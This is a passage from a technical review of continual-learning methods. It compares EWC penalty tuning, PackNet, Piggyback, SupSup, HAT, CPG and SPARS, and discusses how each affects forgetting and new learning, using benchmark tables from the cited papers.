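They also trained networks on the characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time, and tried γ at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all alphabets, with standard deviations across five task orders.

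| Method | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 26.2 ± 4.6 | 60.7 ± 3.8 |
| EWC, separate anchors | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 76.0 ± 3.2 |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0 ± 3.2 | 79.2 ± 1.9 |

A separate network for each alphabet averaged 88.3%. The difference between the two forms of EWC is small compared with the variation across task orders, especially after one pass. But online EWC did at least as well while storing 446,000 numbers instead of 11.1 million. The researchers chose λ and γ for the best average after five passes, not after one.

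A practical way to choose γ is to set 1/(1 − γ) to about the number of recent tasks the network must protect. If the network must keep every task and will not train on any of them again, γ should stay at or very near 1. Changing γ also changes the total penalty, so λ needs retuning. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the penalty 11 times as strong in the long run.

### Does learning time grow exponentially?

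In the one-weight model, new tasks are learned less well because the weight stops short of their optima. Kim (2026) argues in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* that learning also slows down, and that at a fixed λ the time to learn a new task grows exponentially with the number of old ones.

The argument uses Kramers escape theory, a result from physics about how long a randomly jostled particle takes to get out of a valley. The particle stands for the state of the network. One valley is the old solution, another is the new one, and the randomness of gradient steps does the jostling. The escape rate is proportional to exp(−ΔE/s), where ΔE is the height of the barrier between the valleys and s is the noise level. Kim assumes that each old task raises the barrier by λF̄/2, where F̄ is the average importance. After n tasks, the escape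 rate is then

k(n) = k(1) exp[−λF̄(n − 1)/(2s)].

With Kim's example values of λF̄ = 0.10 and s = 0.22, each task lengthens the expected wait by 26%, and ten tasks lengthen it almost tenfold.

This requires the noise to stay constant and the tasks to add equal, independent amounts to the barrier. It also requires a barrier to exist, and Kim's appendix shows that a quadratic loss plus a quadratic penalty has none. Their sum has a single minimum at a weighted average of the two optima, as in the one-weight model, and gradient descent moves toward it without needing noise to cross a barrier.

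Kim obtains a barrier by adding the penalty to a landscape that already has two valleys. The barrier's linear growth is an approximation for weak penalties. Solving the model exactly shows that the second valley exists only while λ(n − 1) is below 1. Once λ(n − 1) reaches 1, the new solution is no longer stable, so more training time would not help the network settle there.

Kim tested the theory on a simulated particle in one dimension, not on a neural network. The simulation raised the barrier by multiplying the whole landscape by a factor that grew with the number of tasks. It therefore confirmed that escape slows exponentially when a barrier grows, but not that EWC creates such a barrier. Kim proposes testing this by counting the training steps a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy on each new task. If the theory is right, the logarithm of that count should rise linearly with the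 number of old tasks.

Existing results give only indirect evidence on whether new tasks take longer to learn as earlier ones accumulate. When Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on an Atari game after one to five others, EWC reached 50–55% of the score of an agent trained on that game alone, and online EWC reached 49–57%. Neither method's score fell steadily as the number of earlier games grew, and almost all of the shortfall was present after just one earlier game. These are final scores rather than learning times, and five games may be too few to reveal a trend.

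Kim suggests reducing λ in proportion to 1/n or increasing the noise as tasks accumulate. Reducing λ preserves plasticity but greatly weakens the protection of early tasks. If the total penalty stays equal to one task's importance, the weight in the earlier model moves halfway to every new optimum. The first task's share of the result then halves each time and falls to 0.2% after ten tasks. More noise could help a network cross barriers, but it could equally push the network out of the old solutions the penalty is meant to protect.

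### Choosing the penalty strength

The right λ depends on the implementation, the tasks and the length of the sequence. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Settle the implementation first, because the best λ depends on how the code computes the Fisher information, as van de Ven found.
2. Sweep λ over powers of ten. The range should run from a value that behaves like fine-tuning to one at which the network barely learns new tasks. Then try a few values between the best two.
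3. For each value, record the accuracy on the first task, on the newest task and on average, after every task. Compare the newest task with fine-tuning and with a fresh network.
4. Choose λ without using the tasks on which the method will be judged.
5. Check that the step size is still small enough for the accumulated penalty.

Part of the first step is deciding where to apply λ in the running total. Ritter and colleagues multiply each task's importance by λ once, when they add it to the total. If code instead multiplies the whole stored total by λ at every task, the factor compounds. With λ = 3, the first task's importance would grow 81-fold over four tasks.

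Huszár's derivation also adds a small constant to every weight's importance, to represent ordinary weight decay during the first task. The constant gives some protection even to weights whose Fisher value is zero.

Ritter and colleagues' sweep of λ on 50 permuted MNIST tasks illustrates the third step. At λ = 1, the network learned the latest task well but lost accuracy on the first, while at λ = 100 it remembered the first but learned the latest less well. With the Kronecker-factored matrix, λ = 3 gave similar accuracy on both and the best average. With the diagonal matrix, they found no value that balanced the two as well. If no value in a sweep gives an acceptable compromise, a finer search is unlikely to help, and the importance estimate or the method needs to change.

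Tuning the penalty without using future tasks is harder. Schwarz and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ and the decay factor γ by average validation accuracy over the whole sequence. The settings can instead be tuned on a separate sequence of tasks, but it should be about as long as the real one because, without decay, the running penalty grows with every task. If only a short sequence is available, a decay factor makes the settings more likely to work on the real one, since the total penalty soon levels off.

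The last step guards against the instability described for the L2 penalty. With several old tasks, the limit on the step size becomes

η (hᵢ + λ Σ Fᵢ) < 2,

where hᵢ is the new task's curvature for weight i and the sum runs over the old tasks. In the one-weight model, the total curvature at task t is t. A step size of 0.1 works for 19 tasks and fails on the twentieth, even if that task is no harder than the others.

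Lowering the step size fixes this but slows learning for all weights. With plain gradient descent, one can instead take the step for the new task's loss alone, call the result w′, and then apply the penalty by setting

wᵢ = (w′ᵢ + ηλFᵢwᵢ*) / (1 + ηλFᵢ),

where Fᵢ is now the accumulated importance. This is always an average of w′ᵢ and the anchor, so a large importance cannot make the weight overshoot. Training still settles at the same point, and the step size only has to suit the new task.

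### When a tuned strength does not carry over

Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of sequence length in *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning*. They trained networks to recognise hand gestures from electrical signals measured on the skin above the muscles, as a prosthetic hand might do. The signals differ from person to person, so they treated each of 27 users as a separate task with the same 12 gestures. They did not give the network the user's identity.

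Ramakrishnan and colleagues used online EWC without a decay factor and first tuned λ on six users, but the values they found did not work for all 27. The accumulating penalty may explain why. If all users contribute equally, the total importance is 5 units when the sixth user arrives and 26 when the last one does, so the same λ gives a penalty more than five times as strong. They cite Kim's theory here, but the simple 1/t model fits the failure just as well, so the failure does not establish exponential slowing.

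When λ was too large, the network's weights froze, yet its accuracy still looked high. The study gives no figures for these runs, but the design of the tasks suggests how this could happen. All users make the same gestures, so a network trained on the first few users can recognise many of the later users' gestures without learning anything more. Because its weights no longer change, it also forgets almost nothing, so final accuracy and forgetting can both look good.

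The researchers detected such networks by measuring training accuracy at the end of each of the last ten tasks, and rejected any that averaged below 60%. They chose λ = 30, the largest value that kept the network plastic through the whole sequence. Their formula omits the factor ½, so this corresponds to λ = 60 in the notation used here. The table gives results for the two types of recurrent network they tested, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a newer design called HGRN.

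| Network | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGRN | Fine-tuning | 64.4 | 17.6 |
| | EWC | 64.1 | 16.8 |
| | Replay | 76.3 | 4.3 |
| LSTM | Fine-tuning | 62.7 | 21.2 |
| | EWC | 68.1 | 16.2 |
| | Replay | 75.7 | 5.8 |

At this strength, EWC did little for the HGRN network and raised the LSTM's accuracy by about five points. Final accuracy plus forgetting was roughly 80–84% for both EWC and fine-tuning, which suggests that they learned each new user about equally well. The weaker penalty mostly avoided impairing new learning, but it also lost most of its protection against forgetting. Replay preserved far more of what the networks had learned with a store of about 20 MB, so it was the better choice wherever keeping users' recordings is allowed.

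Low training accuracy on late tasks is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. The same study found averages of only 27–45% when the training examples were kept in their original order, because long stretches of rest between gestures led the network to give the same answer for every input. When the examples were shuffled and the network's internal memory was reset for each batch, training accuracy was 94–95%. Whether a fixed threshold such as 60% is suitable also depends on how hard the tasks are. Before attributing low accuracy to λ, an evaluator should therefore check whether fine-tuning with the same data order and settings learns the late tasks.

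## PackNet and other ways of reserving weights for each task

PackNet freezes the weights that old tasks use, while a penalty only discourages changes to them. Freezing mainly limits new tasks, which have fewer weights to train and cannot adjust the frozen ones.

### How PackNet works

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, make room by pruning. A large network usually loses little accuracy when its smallest weights are set to zero and the others can adjust. The procedure is:

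1. Train the network on the first task, or start from a network that someone has already trained.
2. In each layer, sort the weights by absolute size and set the smallest to zero. Mallya and Lazebnik remove 50% or 75%.
3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task to recover the accuracy lost in pruning.
4. Freeze the survivors and record in the mask that they belong to this task.
5. Give the next task its own head and train the zeroed weights on it. All frozen weights stay active, so the new task can use what earlier tasks learned.
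6. Prune and retrain again, but only among the weights that this task has just trained. Repeat until the tasks or the free weights run out.

Pruning and retraining make each task take about 1.5 times as long as plain fine-tuning. Because PackNet prunes every layer by the same percentage, it leaves free weights at every depth. Mallya and Lazebnik found that training only the freed weights near the output worked better than training a new head alone, but the largest gain came from also training the freed weights in the convolutional layers below, which scan the image with small filters.

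The earlier network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates the steps. Task A's target is 1 for the input (1, 1), and training leaves both weights at 0.5. If pruning removes w₁, the output falls to 0.5 and task A's loss rises to 0.25, but retraining raises w₂ to 1 and brings the loss back to 0. PackNet then freezes w₂. Task B's target is 1 for the input (1, 0), so training solves it by moving w₁ from 0 to 1.

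With both weights active, the network's output on task A's input is now 2, which is wrong. Task A's mask switches w₁ off and restores the output of 1. An old task is therefore safe only if the network applies the right mask, which requires the task identity. If the identity is unknown, the network has to run once per mask, because each mask changes the signals that pass from layer to layer, and a separate method is needed to choose among the outputs.

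The guarantee also holds only if everything an old task uses stays fixed. All tasks share the biases and the batch-normalisation settings, which rescale the signals inside the network, so Mallya and Lazebnik freeze these after the first task. Giving each task its own biases instead changed the error by no more than 0.1 points. Setting a frozen weight's gradient to zero may not keep it fixed, since weight decay still shrinks the weight and leftover momentum can still move it. Restoring the frozen values after every step avoids both problems. An old task's outputs should be identical before and after training on a new one, which is simple to check.

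### How quickly the free weights run out

Mallya and Lazebnik worked mainly with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights, not counting its output layer. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pruning 50% after ImageNet and 75% after each later task gives the following budget, in millions of weights.

| Task | Free to train | Kept after pruning | Free afterwards |
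|---|---|---|---|
| I (ImageNet) | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| II | 67 | 16.75 | 50.25 |
| III | 50.25 | 12.6 | 37.7 |
| IV | 37.7 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| X | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

In general, if the network has N weights, the first round prunes a fraction p₁ and later rounds prune a fraction p, then for every task k after the first

weights kept by task k = N p₁ (1 − p) pᵏ⁻²

weights free after task k = N p₁ pᵏ⁻¹.

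The free weights never quite run out, but with 75% pruning each task keeps 75% as many as the one before it, so the tenth task keeps a tenth as many as the second. Pruning 90% would slow the decline. The second task would keep 6.7 million weights, and 26 million would still be free after the tenth.

An equal split avoids the decline. With T tasks, each keeps N/T weights, so task k must prune a fraction (T − k)/(T − k + 1) of the weights it trained. For four tasks, the fractions are 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, and each task keeps 33.5 million weights. For ten tasks, each keeps 13.4 million. In the 20-task robot-arm sequence, each task keeps 5% of the weights.

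An equal split requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. If an eleventh task arrives after a ten-way split, it can train only a new head, and if only five arrive, half the network stays unused. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, describe the same difficulty for any network of fixed size, including one trained with EWC. The right size depends on how many tasks will come and how much they have in common, neither of which is known at the start. Although an equal split lets each task keep the same number of weights, later tasks have fewer to train. The last of ten tasks can train only 10% of the network and has to use the other 90% unchanged.

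### The 2017 results

Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks to the ImageNet network: classifying 200 species of birds, 196 models of cars and 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong. The PackNet figures are averages over all six orders of the three tasks, with three runs per order.

| Task | Separate networks | PackNet, 75% pruned first | PackNet, 50% pruned first | Distillation | New head only |
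|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.87 | 29.33 | 39.23 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 22.57 | 24.95 | 25.72 | 30.42 | 36.76 |
| Cars | 13.97 | 15.75 | 18.08 | 22.97 | 56.42 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 9.75 | 10.09 | 15.21 | 20.50 |
| Storage (MB) | 2,173 | 595 | 595 | 562 | 562 |

The separate networks are copies of the ImageNet network, each fine-tuned on one task, so the difference between the first two columns is the accuracy lost by sharing a network under PackNet. When 75% of the weights were pruned first, the loss was 2.4 points for birds, 1.8 for cars and 1.1 for flowers. Sharing cut storage by almost three quarters. Distillation from the network's old outputs did worse than PackNet on all four tasks.

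PackNet increases the error on ImageNet only once, when it prunes the ImageNet weights. Raising this first pruning from 50% to 75% added 1.5 percentage points to the ImageNet error and cut the error on cars by 2.3 points. This is a trade-off between stability and plasticity, but the practitioner makes it before the new tasks arrive and can measure the harm to the old task immediately. With a penalty, the harm to old tasks appears only during later training.

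New tasks lost little accuracy under heavy pruning. Mallya and Lazebnik added one task to the half-pruned network and then removed 90% of the weights it had trained, which left 5% of the network's weights reserved for that task. Error after retraining rose from 15.75% to 17.84% for cars, from 24.13% to 24.72% for birds and from 8.96% to 9.48% for flowers. With 50% pruning, error after retraining was lower than before pruning for all three tasks, probably because fewer weights reduced overfitting.

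PackNet also worked for a large new task, Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs, more than ImageNet, showing 365 kinds of scenes. A separate network had an error of 46.35% on Places365. PackNet had 46.99% when 75% of the weights were pruned first and 47.44% when 50% were. A network trained jointly on ImageNet and Places365 did slightly better on the scenes, at 45.98%, but its ImageNet error was 33.49%, well above PackNet's. The PackNet versions trained on the scenes for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 60–90 for the other networks.

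VGG-16 is an old, highly redundant design, so it suits pruning unusually well. The more compact ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 still came within about 2.5 points of separate networks on birds and cars. They beat separate networks on flowers, the smallest dataset, with 2,040 training images. Restricting what the network can change seems to have limited overfitting, as with the L2 penalty on small datasets.

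Pruning whole filters worked much less well than pruning individual weights. Its advantage is that old filters receive no input from new ones, so one run of the network can serve every task. But Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of VGG-16's filters without substantially harming ImageNet accuracy, and 3,730 of the 4,000 removed came from the fully connected layers near the output. This left few free weights in the lower layers, where new tasks need them. Error on birds was 35.73%, hardly better than with a new head alone, compared with 24.23% when they pruned individual weights.

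The masks take little space. Once a task has frozen a weight, every later task uses it too, so PackNet can store just the number of the task that first used each weight. For T tasks, that takes log₂ T bits per weight, rounded up. Four tasks need two bits per weight, or about 34 MB for VGG-16, which is 1/16 of the network's size. Mallya and Lazebnik's code used a full byte per weight because their software did not support smaller units.

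### Why later tasks do worse

PackNet's error on a task rises the later the task is added, which the averages over task orders don't show. With the budget in the first table, Mallya and Lazebnik measured an error of 16.00% on cars when they added that task first after ImageNet, 18.34% when they added it second and 19.91% when they added it third. Across the three datasets, moving a task from first to third raised its error by 3 points on average. They advise adding the hardest or least related task first when the order can be chosen.

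In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) repeated the test with five added tasks: birds, cars, flowers, paintings (classified by artist) and hand-drawn sketches. They tried this order and its reverse, so birds and sketches each came first once and last once. The table gives the errors (%).

| Network | Size (MB) | Birds first | Birds last | Sketches first | Sketches last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
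| VGG-16 | 537 | 22.30 | 29.69 | 24.88 | 28.62 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 537 | 20.21 | 23.82 | 23.53 | 25.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 94 | 19.59 | 28.62 | 21.30 | 23.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28 | 19.26 | 30.36 | 21.08 | 25.35 |

Networks always did worse on a task when it was trained last, by between 2 and 11 points. DenseNet-121, the smallest network, lost the most on both tasks, but size alone does not explain the pattern, since one version of VGG-16 lost twice as many points as the other, equally large version.

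Later tasks have fewer free weights and must work with more frozen weights that were trained for earlier tasks. In the two-weight example, w₂ is frozen at 1, so a later task that maps (0, 1) to 0 will fail whatever the value of w₁. Only switching w₂ off would help, but PackNet keeps every frozen weight active.

The results for cars suggest that the number of weights a task keeps doesn't fully explain its error. The car task kept 6.7 million weights when it was added first and pruned by 90%, and its error was 17.84%. When it was added third, it kept 9.4 million weights, yet its error was higher, at 19.91%. But it then had only 37.7 million weights to train before pruning, compared with 67 million when it was added first, so a shortage of weights during training could still have contributed.

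The flowers task came third in both orders of the five-task test, with the same number of free weights each time. On ResNet-50, its error was 6.96% after birds and cars but 9.45% after sketches and paintings, which fits the idea that unsuitable frozen features hinder learning. But on the other three networks, the order hardly mattered for flowers.

Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, provide the best evidence on the two causes. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and compared PackNet with a version that adds new weights when needed. Their own method, CPG, also adds weights, but lets each new task pick which frozen ones to use. Grouping their accuracy figures (%) into blocks of five tasks gives:

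| Method | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–10 | Tasks 11–15 | Tasks 16–20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 77.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| PackNet | 76.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| PackNet with growth | 76.6 | 81.4 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| CPG (growth and picking) | 77.9 | 85.9 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

PackNet kept up with separate networks for five tasks and then fell 13–17 points behind. Letting the network grow to twice its size removed most of that gap, so the shortage of free weights was the main cause here. CPG, which picks which old weights each new task uses, raised the average by another 3.8 points even though its network grew only to 1.5 times the original size. Hung and colleagues compare the frozen weights to inertia because, when a new task has to use all of them, the few trainable weights have little influence and learning slows. Picking lets a new task avoid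 unsuitable features, but it also gives the task more freedom to learn, since choosing old weights is itself a way of learning. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

### Masks over weights that never change

Piggyback, by Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, avoids using up weights by fixing all the weights of a pretrained network and learning only a mask and a head for each new task. A new task can therefore switch off features that don't suit it, but cannot give the weights new values.

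Gradient descent can't train a mask of zeros and ones directly, so Piggyback trains a score for each weight. Every score starts at 0.01, and the network uses a weight only if its score is at least 0.005. The gradient for the mask entry is the weight times its input times the gradient at the unit's output, and training applies this gradient to the score. If the weight is 0.5, the input 2 and the output gradient 1, the score's gradient is also 1. With plain gradient steps of size 0.001, the score falls to 0.004 after six steps and the weight switches off. After training, each task keeps only its mask, which takes one bit per weight and so adds about 3% to the storage of a network with 32-bit weights.

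On VGG-16, Mallya and colleagues matched the accuracy of separate networks on all five added tasks. The error for birds was 20.99%, against 21.30% for a separate network and 22.30–29.69% for PackNet. The order of the tasks has no effect, because no task changes anything that another one uses. The mask for flowers, which resemble ImageNet's photographs, removed 4.5% of the weights, and the mask for paintings removed 34%.

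However, the method depends strongly on the starting network. With ResNet-50, the error for birds was 18.41% after pretraining on ImageNet, 28.50% after pretraining on Places365 and 66.24% with random starting weights. On deeper networks, the error was also about 2 points higher than with a separate network for each task, and 4–6 points higher for paintings. Task-specific batch normalisation cut the error for paintings on ResNet-50 from 28.67% to 25.92%, compared with 24.40% for a separate network. Added tasks also cannot help each other, because they share only the original network.

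SupSup, introduced in *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020), extends this idea to a network whose weights are random and never trained. For each task, it searches for a mask that leaves a good network. Only the masks need storing, because the weights can be regenerated from the random seed. On 100 tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, SupSup reached 88.7% accuracy with 101 MB of storage, while separate networks reached 92.6% with 10,223 MB.

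SupSup can also work without being told which task an input belongs to. The right mask should give a confident answer and the wrong ones an unsure answer. Entropy measures how unsure an answer is. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. The simplest method tries every mask and takes the answer with the lowest entropy. To avoid running the network once per task, Wortsman and colleagues blend all k masks, each with a share of 1/k. They then use a single gradient computation to choose the mask whose share, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest.

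This method worked for 2,500 permuted MNIST tasks. After 250 of them, accuracy was 94.9% without task identity, compared with 33.9% for online EWC after only ten tasks in the same test. But shuffled pixels make tasks unusually easy to tell apart. For digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues needed 128 images from the same task to identify it. They also report that the choice of mask fails on harder problems when a network is overconfident about inputs from the wrong task. SupSup's tasks share little beyond the random weights, although starting each new mask from the average of earlier masks helped later tasks.

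### Learning how much to reserve

PackNet gives every task the same percentage of what is left, whether the task is easy or hard. Hard attention to the task, or HAT, lets training decide instead. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, put the mask on units rather than on single weights and learn it together with the weights. Each unit's output is multiplied by

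a = σ(s e),

where e is a number learned for that unit and task, s is a scaling factor and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Early in each epoch s is almost zero, so every a is close to 0.5 and all units take part. By the end of the epoch s is 400. A unit with e = 0.02 then has a = 0.9997, and one with e = −0.02 has a = 0.0003, so the mask is practically on or off.

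For later tasks, HAT stores the highest value of a that each unit has had on any old task. It multiplies the gradient of the weight between two units by

1 − min(a_in, a_out),

where a_in and a_out are the stored values for the units at the two ends. If old tasks use both units, the factor is zero and the weight is frozen. If they use only one, the weight can change freely, because the old tasks' masks switch off the other unit. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) gives the same account of why changes to unused units do not affect an old task's output.

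The loss also includes a penalty on the units each task uses, except those that earlier tasks already use. This encourages sharing and leaves room for later tasks. Serrà and colleagues also used the masks to shrink a network trained on a single task. The size it needed ranged from 1% of the original for MNIST to 21% for CIFAR-100, so no fixed pruning percentage could suit both.

"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task" tests HAT on eight image datasets in ten random orders, with networks of equal size. Its score, called the forgetting ratio, is 0 when accuracy equals that of a jointly trained network and −1 when accuracy is no better than chance. Despite its name, the ratio also falls when a network never learned a task properly.

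| Method | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |

PathNet reserves routes through blocks of the network, and progressive networks reserve a fixed set of weights for each task. Neither can forget, so any accuracy they lose comes from learning a task less well in the first place. PathNet learned the first task well but had increasing difficulty with later ones, while progressive networks did worse from the start because each task received only a small part of the total weights. HAT did better by allocating weights according to need. However, its network is still finite, and two settings must be chosen. A strong penalty on using units leaves room for later tasks but can lower accuracy on the current one. A small final value of s lets the network adapt more easily but allows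 forgetting. HAT also needs the task's identity to select the mask.

*Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (2023) describes winning subnetworks, a method that learns a score for each weight alongside the weight itself. Each task uses a set percentage of the weights, chosen by highest score, which may include frozen weights from earlier tasks. Unlike PackNet, the method can therefore leave out old weights that do not help, and unlike SupSup, it trains the new ones. A later study collected results for ten tasks made from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where winning subnetworks reached 49.4% and SupSup 40.3%. The percentage of weights per task is still fixed in advance, and the number of untrained weights still shrinks as tasks are added.

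### Adding weights instead of dividing them

In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) avoid running out of free weights by adding a new column of layers for each task and freezing all earlier columns. The new column receives features from the old ones and can learn how much to use them. On Atari games and three-dimensional mazes, this method outperformed pretraining and fine-tuning. Adapters follow a similar principle, adding small sets of weights to large pretrained models.

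In progressive networks, the number of weights grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, because each task adds a column, and each column also needs connections to all earlier ones. After 20 tasks, the system is at least as large as 20 separate networks, each the size of one column, so the connections have to improve learning enough to justify that size. If the total size is fixed, each column must be narrow, which is why progressive networks started behind in the test by Serrà and colleagues.

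CPG, the method of Hung and colleagues, grows only when it has to. It works as follows:

1. Set an accuracy goal for the new task.
2. Train the free weights, together with a Piggyback-style mask that picks which frozen weights to use.
3. If the network misses the goal, add filters or units and train again.
4. Prune the task's own weights a few at a time, retraining after each round, for as long as accuracy stays at the goal.
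5. Freeze what remains and release the rest.

On the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, CPG beat separate networks by 2.1 points on average. Its network grew to 1.5 times the original number of weights, and free weights equal to 0.41 times the original number remained. Including masks, heads and normalisation settings, it took 278 MB, compared with 2,565 MB for 20 separate networks. CPG also fitted four tasks on photographs of faces into one network without growth, but this left only 0.3% of the weights free, so a fifth task would probably have required the network to grow.

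The weak point is the accuracy goal, which Hung and colleagues set to the average accuracy of five networks fine-tuned separately on the same task. This requires extra training, which is undesirable in a real system. The network grows unnecessarily if the goal is too high and may learn the task poorly if it is too low. In their tests, higher goals improved accuracy but used up all the free weights. Raghunathan and colleagues object that a missed goal may reflect a training problem rather than a lack of capacity, and they add units only when measurements of a layer's activity and Fisher information both suggest that the layer is full.

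Freezing the old tasks' weights protects those tasks from harmful changes, but in most of these designs it also prevents helpful ones. A new task can use old features, but what it learns cannot improve the old tasks.

### Partial freezing

*Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (2023) introduces SPG, a method that reduces each weight's gradient in proportion to the weight's importance for old tasks, instead of freezing the weight completely. If a weight's importance is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, its gradient shrinks to a tenth of its original size. SPG is meant to leave more capacity for new tasks and let them refine features that old tasks also use.

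A penalty changes where training settles, whereas shrinking a gradient only slows the approach to that point. Given enough steps, a weight with a reduced gradient can move as far as an unprotected one, so the protection depends on how long training lasts. Adam largely cancels a constant reduction applied to the gradient beforehand, because it divides each gradient by its recent average size. Code that uses Adam should instead shrink the step that Adam produces.

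*SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, October 2026) freezes some weights, penalizes changes to others and leaves the rest free. After each task, it ranks the weights by Fisher information or by a similar score that needs no labels, and freezes the most important ones (200,000 per task in its task-incremental tests). It applies an EWC-style penalty to the weights next to each frozen one in the same small filter (up to eight). The frozen weights from all tasks form one shared set, so the network needs no masks at test time and can also be used without knowing which task an input belongs to.

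The reported accuracies (%) below are for ten TinyImageNet tasks with known task identity, averaged over all tasks seen so far and all stages of the sequence.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft masks (SPG) | 21.1 |
| SupSup | 40.3 |
| Memory aware synapses | 45.1 |
| Winning subnetworks | 49.4 |
| SPARS | 61.6 |
| Joint training | 82.1 |

Aldaajani and colleagues ran only SPARS and copied the other figures from earlier papers, which may have used different networks and training. The SPG figure seems inconsistent with the SPG paper, which reports clear gains over strong competitors. On five tasks made from CIFAR-10, SPARS reached 89.4%, below the best replay method's 96.7%.

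Their own checks also cast doubt on whether the partial freezing explains the result. In class-incremental tests, raising the number of weights frozen for each later task from 100,000 to 700,000 changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The penalty's gradient was only about 0.001% as large as the new task's gradient, so the weights it was meant to restrain could change almost freely. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat but hardly changed accuracy.

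Other choices may matter more than how SPARS selects the weights to protect. Aldaajani and colleagues trained everything below the head with a step size of 0.00001, against 0.9 for the head. Steps that small keep all the weights near their old values, important or not, and the comparison includes no network fine-tuned with the same step sizes. Without task identity, SPARS reached 36.1% on TinyImageNet, 6 points above the best competitor, but in that test it replaced the trained head with a statistical classifier that models how each class's features vary. That classifier alone beat a simpler one by about 8 points on the same features through most of the sequence. SPARS protected at most 27% of its weights, which left ample room for new tasks. Crediting its results to how it chose those weights would require a test in which every method uses the same step sizes and classifier.

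## How much new learning is lost: the comparative experiments

Continual World, the sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks, provides the most direct evidence of how much the constraints reduce new learning. It compares penalties, PackNet and fine-tuning with agents trained from scratch, on tasks related enough for earlier learning to help. Wołczyk and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the full sequence of 20 tasks, where the last ten tasks repeat the first ten.

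The agents learn by soft actor-critic, a standard method for robot control that trains two networks. The actor chooses the arm's movements, and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. The penalties were all running penalties, and Wołczyk and colleagues applied them and PackNet only to the actor, because the critic is needed only during training and penalising it made results worse.

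| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2 penalty | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Memory aware synapses (MAS) | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Full replay | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Success just after training equals final success plus forgetting. Forward transfer compares the agent's learning curve with a fresh agent's. Wołczyk and colleagues estimate that a good method should reach a forward transfer of 0.46, which fine-tuning would achieve if each task directly followed the most helpful earlier one.

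All three penalties almost eliminated forgetting, but agents trained with them learned the new tasks less well. Their success just after training was 0.16 to 0.33 lower than with fine-tuning, and they learned more slowly than agents starting from scratch. PackNet prevented forgetting and, on average, learned new tasks as well as fine-tuning did, although both were well below 0.46.

One task, pushing an object to a target, accounts for much of EWC's negative score. Agents trained from scratch learn it quickly, so the formula for forward transfer magnifies any shortfall. EWC scored −0.81 on this task on the first pass and −1.83 on the second. Without it, EWC's average rises to −0.06 and fine-tuning's to 0.27. The gap between them shrinks only from 0.39 to 0.33, so EWC still learned more slowly than fine-tuning on the other tasks.

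The order of the tasks also matters. Over 20 random orders of the ten tasks, forward transfer averaged 0.17 for fine-tuning, −0.04 for PackNet, −0.31 for EWC and −0.73 for the L2 penalty. In the standard order, PackNet scored 0.21 and EWC 0.05. The standard order was therefore favourable for both methods, and PackNet's apparent lack of harm to new learning does not hold for every order.

### Learning the same tasks again

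The agent learned more slowly when tasks returned, although an agent that has kept its skills should learn faster, even with a new head. The forward transfer given below for each pass is the average of the scores for individual tasks.

| Method | First pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| L2 penalty | −0.64 | −0.86 | −0.22 |
| EWC | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.40 |
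| MAS | −0.36 | −0.68 | −0.32 |
| PackNet | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

The penalised agents had forgotten almost nothing by the second pass, but they learned the same tasks more slowly than in the first. Keeping a skill in the old head evidently did little to help a new head learn it.

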